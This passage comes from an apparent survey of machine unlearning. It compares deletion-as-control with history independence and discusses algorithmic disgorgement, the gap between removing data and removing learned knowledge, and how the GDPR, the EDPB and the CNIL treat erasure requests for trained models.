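The theorem doesn't hold in reverse. A company could collect data until a fixed date, train a model with (ε, δ)-differential privacy, delete the dataset and ignore all later deletion requests. Cohen and colleagues prove that this satisfies (ε, δ)-deletion-as-control, because the same model would have been nearly as likely if Alice had not taken part. Nobody can compare versions from before and after her request, because the company never has to update the model.

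Suppose 1,000 people contributed to such a model and all ask for deletion. The dataset is now logically empty, so history independence requires a model like one trained on no data, which would be nearly useless. Deletion-as-control lets the company keep the original model with no loss of accuracy.

Suppose the company counts its 1,000 users, adds Laplace noise of scale 1 and stores the result. The stored count satisfies deletion-as-control with ε = 1, but no useful (ε, δ) guarantee of history independence can hold. After everyone has left, the stored number is still about 1,000. If nobody had ever joined, the chance of a number above 500 would be less than e⁻⁵⁰⁰.

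The table compares three systems under the definitions in this section, assuming that the company stores its data in a history-independent form.

| System | History independence | Deletion-as-control | Undeleted safety | Privacy with retroactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact total, updated after each deletion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact median, updated after each deletion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
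| Differentially private model, never updated | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The last system fails the final column because it ignores deletions and so isn't retroactive, while the first two fail because they aren't private.

Which criterion is better depends on why people want deletion. For individual requests, the case for deletion-as-control rests partly on Cohen and colleagues' view that negligible influence does not need to be removed. The GDPR also gives the right of erasure to individuals, not groups. Updating a model can also expose both the people whose data was deleted and those whose data remains, so leaving a private model alone may protect them better than retraining it.

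But ε grows with the number of people deleted, so the guarantee can be very weak for a large group. The model may have learned a great deal from the group as a whole, even though it reveals little about any one member.

This matters most when the company had no right to the data. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to give up models it had built from improperly obtained data. This remedy, known as algorithmic disgorgement, is meant to deprive the company of any benefit from the data. Cohen and colleagues say that differential privacy should not shield a company from such an order, although they cite work by Achille and colleagues that describes differential privacy as in many ways the "gold standard" for disgorgement.

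History independence is closer to the purpose of disgorgement, because a model retrained without the data can't benefit from it if the reference procedure also chooses settings such as hyperparameters again without the data. An order to destroy the model goes further, because it also removes what the model learned from lawfully collected data and the company has to pay for any replacement.

### Removing data without removing knowledge

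Even perfect retraining doesn't remove what a model can work out from the remaining data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, say that people use "unlearning" for two goals: removing the influence of particular training data and stopping a model from producing certain outputs. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can be seen as a model retrained without Disney's copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet it still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked. Its training data included people's own photographs, some apparently taken at Disney theme parks.

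A retrained model can also reveal personal facts about someone whose data was deleted. Suppose a patient has her records deleted, and the hospital retrains its model on thousands of similar patients. If someone enters her age, address and medication, the model may still correctly infer her illness. The warfarin attack that Cao and Yang described also relied on a general relationship between patients' doses, demographic facts and genetic markers. Deleting one patient's records would probably leave that relationship almost unchanged.

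An auditor who compares the model with retrained ones should accept these inferences, because the retrained models make them too. Retraining resolves the patient's complaint if she objected to the use of her records without her consent, but not if she wanted nobody to learn of her illness from the model. A company that stores the model's guess about her has created a new record, which it may have to delete. According to Bogen and colleagues, California's privacy regulators treat inferred facts as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone.

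The problem is greater for concepts and abilities, because they have no obvious forget set. Removing "Spiderman" from an image generator might mean deleting official artwork, photographs of people in Halloween costumes, or every comic book. Each choice gives a different reference model. The knowledge needed to design a toxic molecule may be spread over many ordinary chemistry texts, so a proof that a company removed a list of documents doesn't show that its model lacks this ability. A user may also be able to restore missing knowledge by supplying it in the prompt, which Shumailov and colleagues call "ununlearning".

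The alternative is to suppress outputs, by further training or with a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. This can work on knowledge the model inferred, but it leaves the weights or the underlying data in place, and it is never completely reliable. A filter can also conflict with history independence, as a list of deleted records does, because to block a deleted person's phone number it has to store that number or something computed from it.

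### What data protection law requires

The right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR has exceptions, such as legal obligations and some kinds of research. The article doesn't mention trained models. Researchers often assume it covers them, but Bogen and colleagues say this is still under debate.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data of people in the training set or obtain it through queries, whether intentionally or not. The authorities must decide case by case, considering all the means that the company or someone else is reasonably likely to use.

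Passing this test doesn't imply equivalence to retraining, or vice versa. A model retrained perfectly without Alice's records may still reproduce Bob's, so it isn't anonymous. Conversely, a model could be anonymous without any unlearning if nobody can extract personal data from it. Differential privacy might help a company show this, but Cohen and colleagues describe its legal status as unresolved.

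The EDPB also considers a company that trains a model on unlawfully processed data and then makes the model anonymous. If operating the model no longer involves personal data, the original violation should not affect the lawfulness of its later use. The company could then keep the benefit of the data, which disgorgement is meant to prevent. Authorities can still penalise the original violation, and they have discretion over which measures to use. A summary by the law firm CMS, *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, lists measures including fines, erasure of part or all of the dataset, and an order to retrain the model.

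France's data protection authority, the CNIL, expects companies to handle requests concerning a model mainly by retraining it, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. Companies can retrain periodically, so that one run covers many requests, and must then provide the updated model to its users. Companies that develop generative models should also query their models to find out what they may have memorised about a person.

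But the CNIL accepts in *AI and GDPR* that cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulties may sometimes justify refusing a request. Even when a company must comply, the CNIL will consider which solutions are reasonable and may allow more time. Its guidance *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* adds that a company that can't identify the people in its training data need not keep the data just to be able to retrain later. A company that hasn't kept the data couldn't use many exact unlearning methods, because they need the retain set.

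Neither authority appears to require statistical equivalence to a retrained model. Bogen and colleagues also cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain links from searches for a person's name in the member states, but not necessarily to delete the information from its underlying storage. A company could satisfy such an order while failing every form of history independence. Proof of exact unlearning would help a company show it had removed one person's data, but a regulator could still ask what the model reveals about everyone else.
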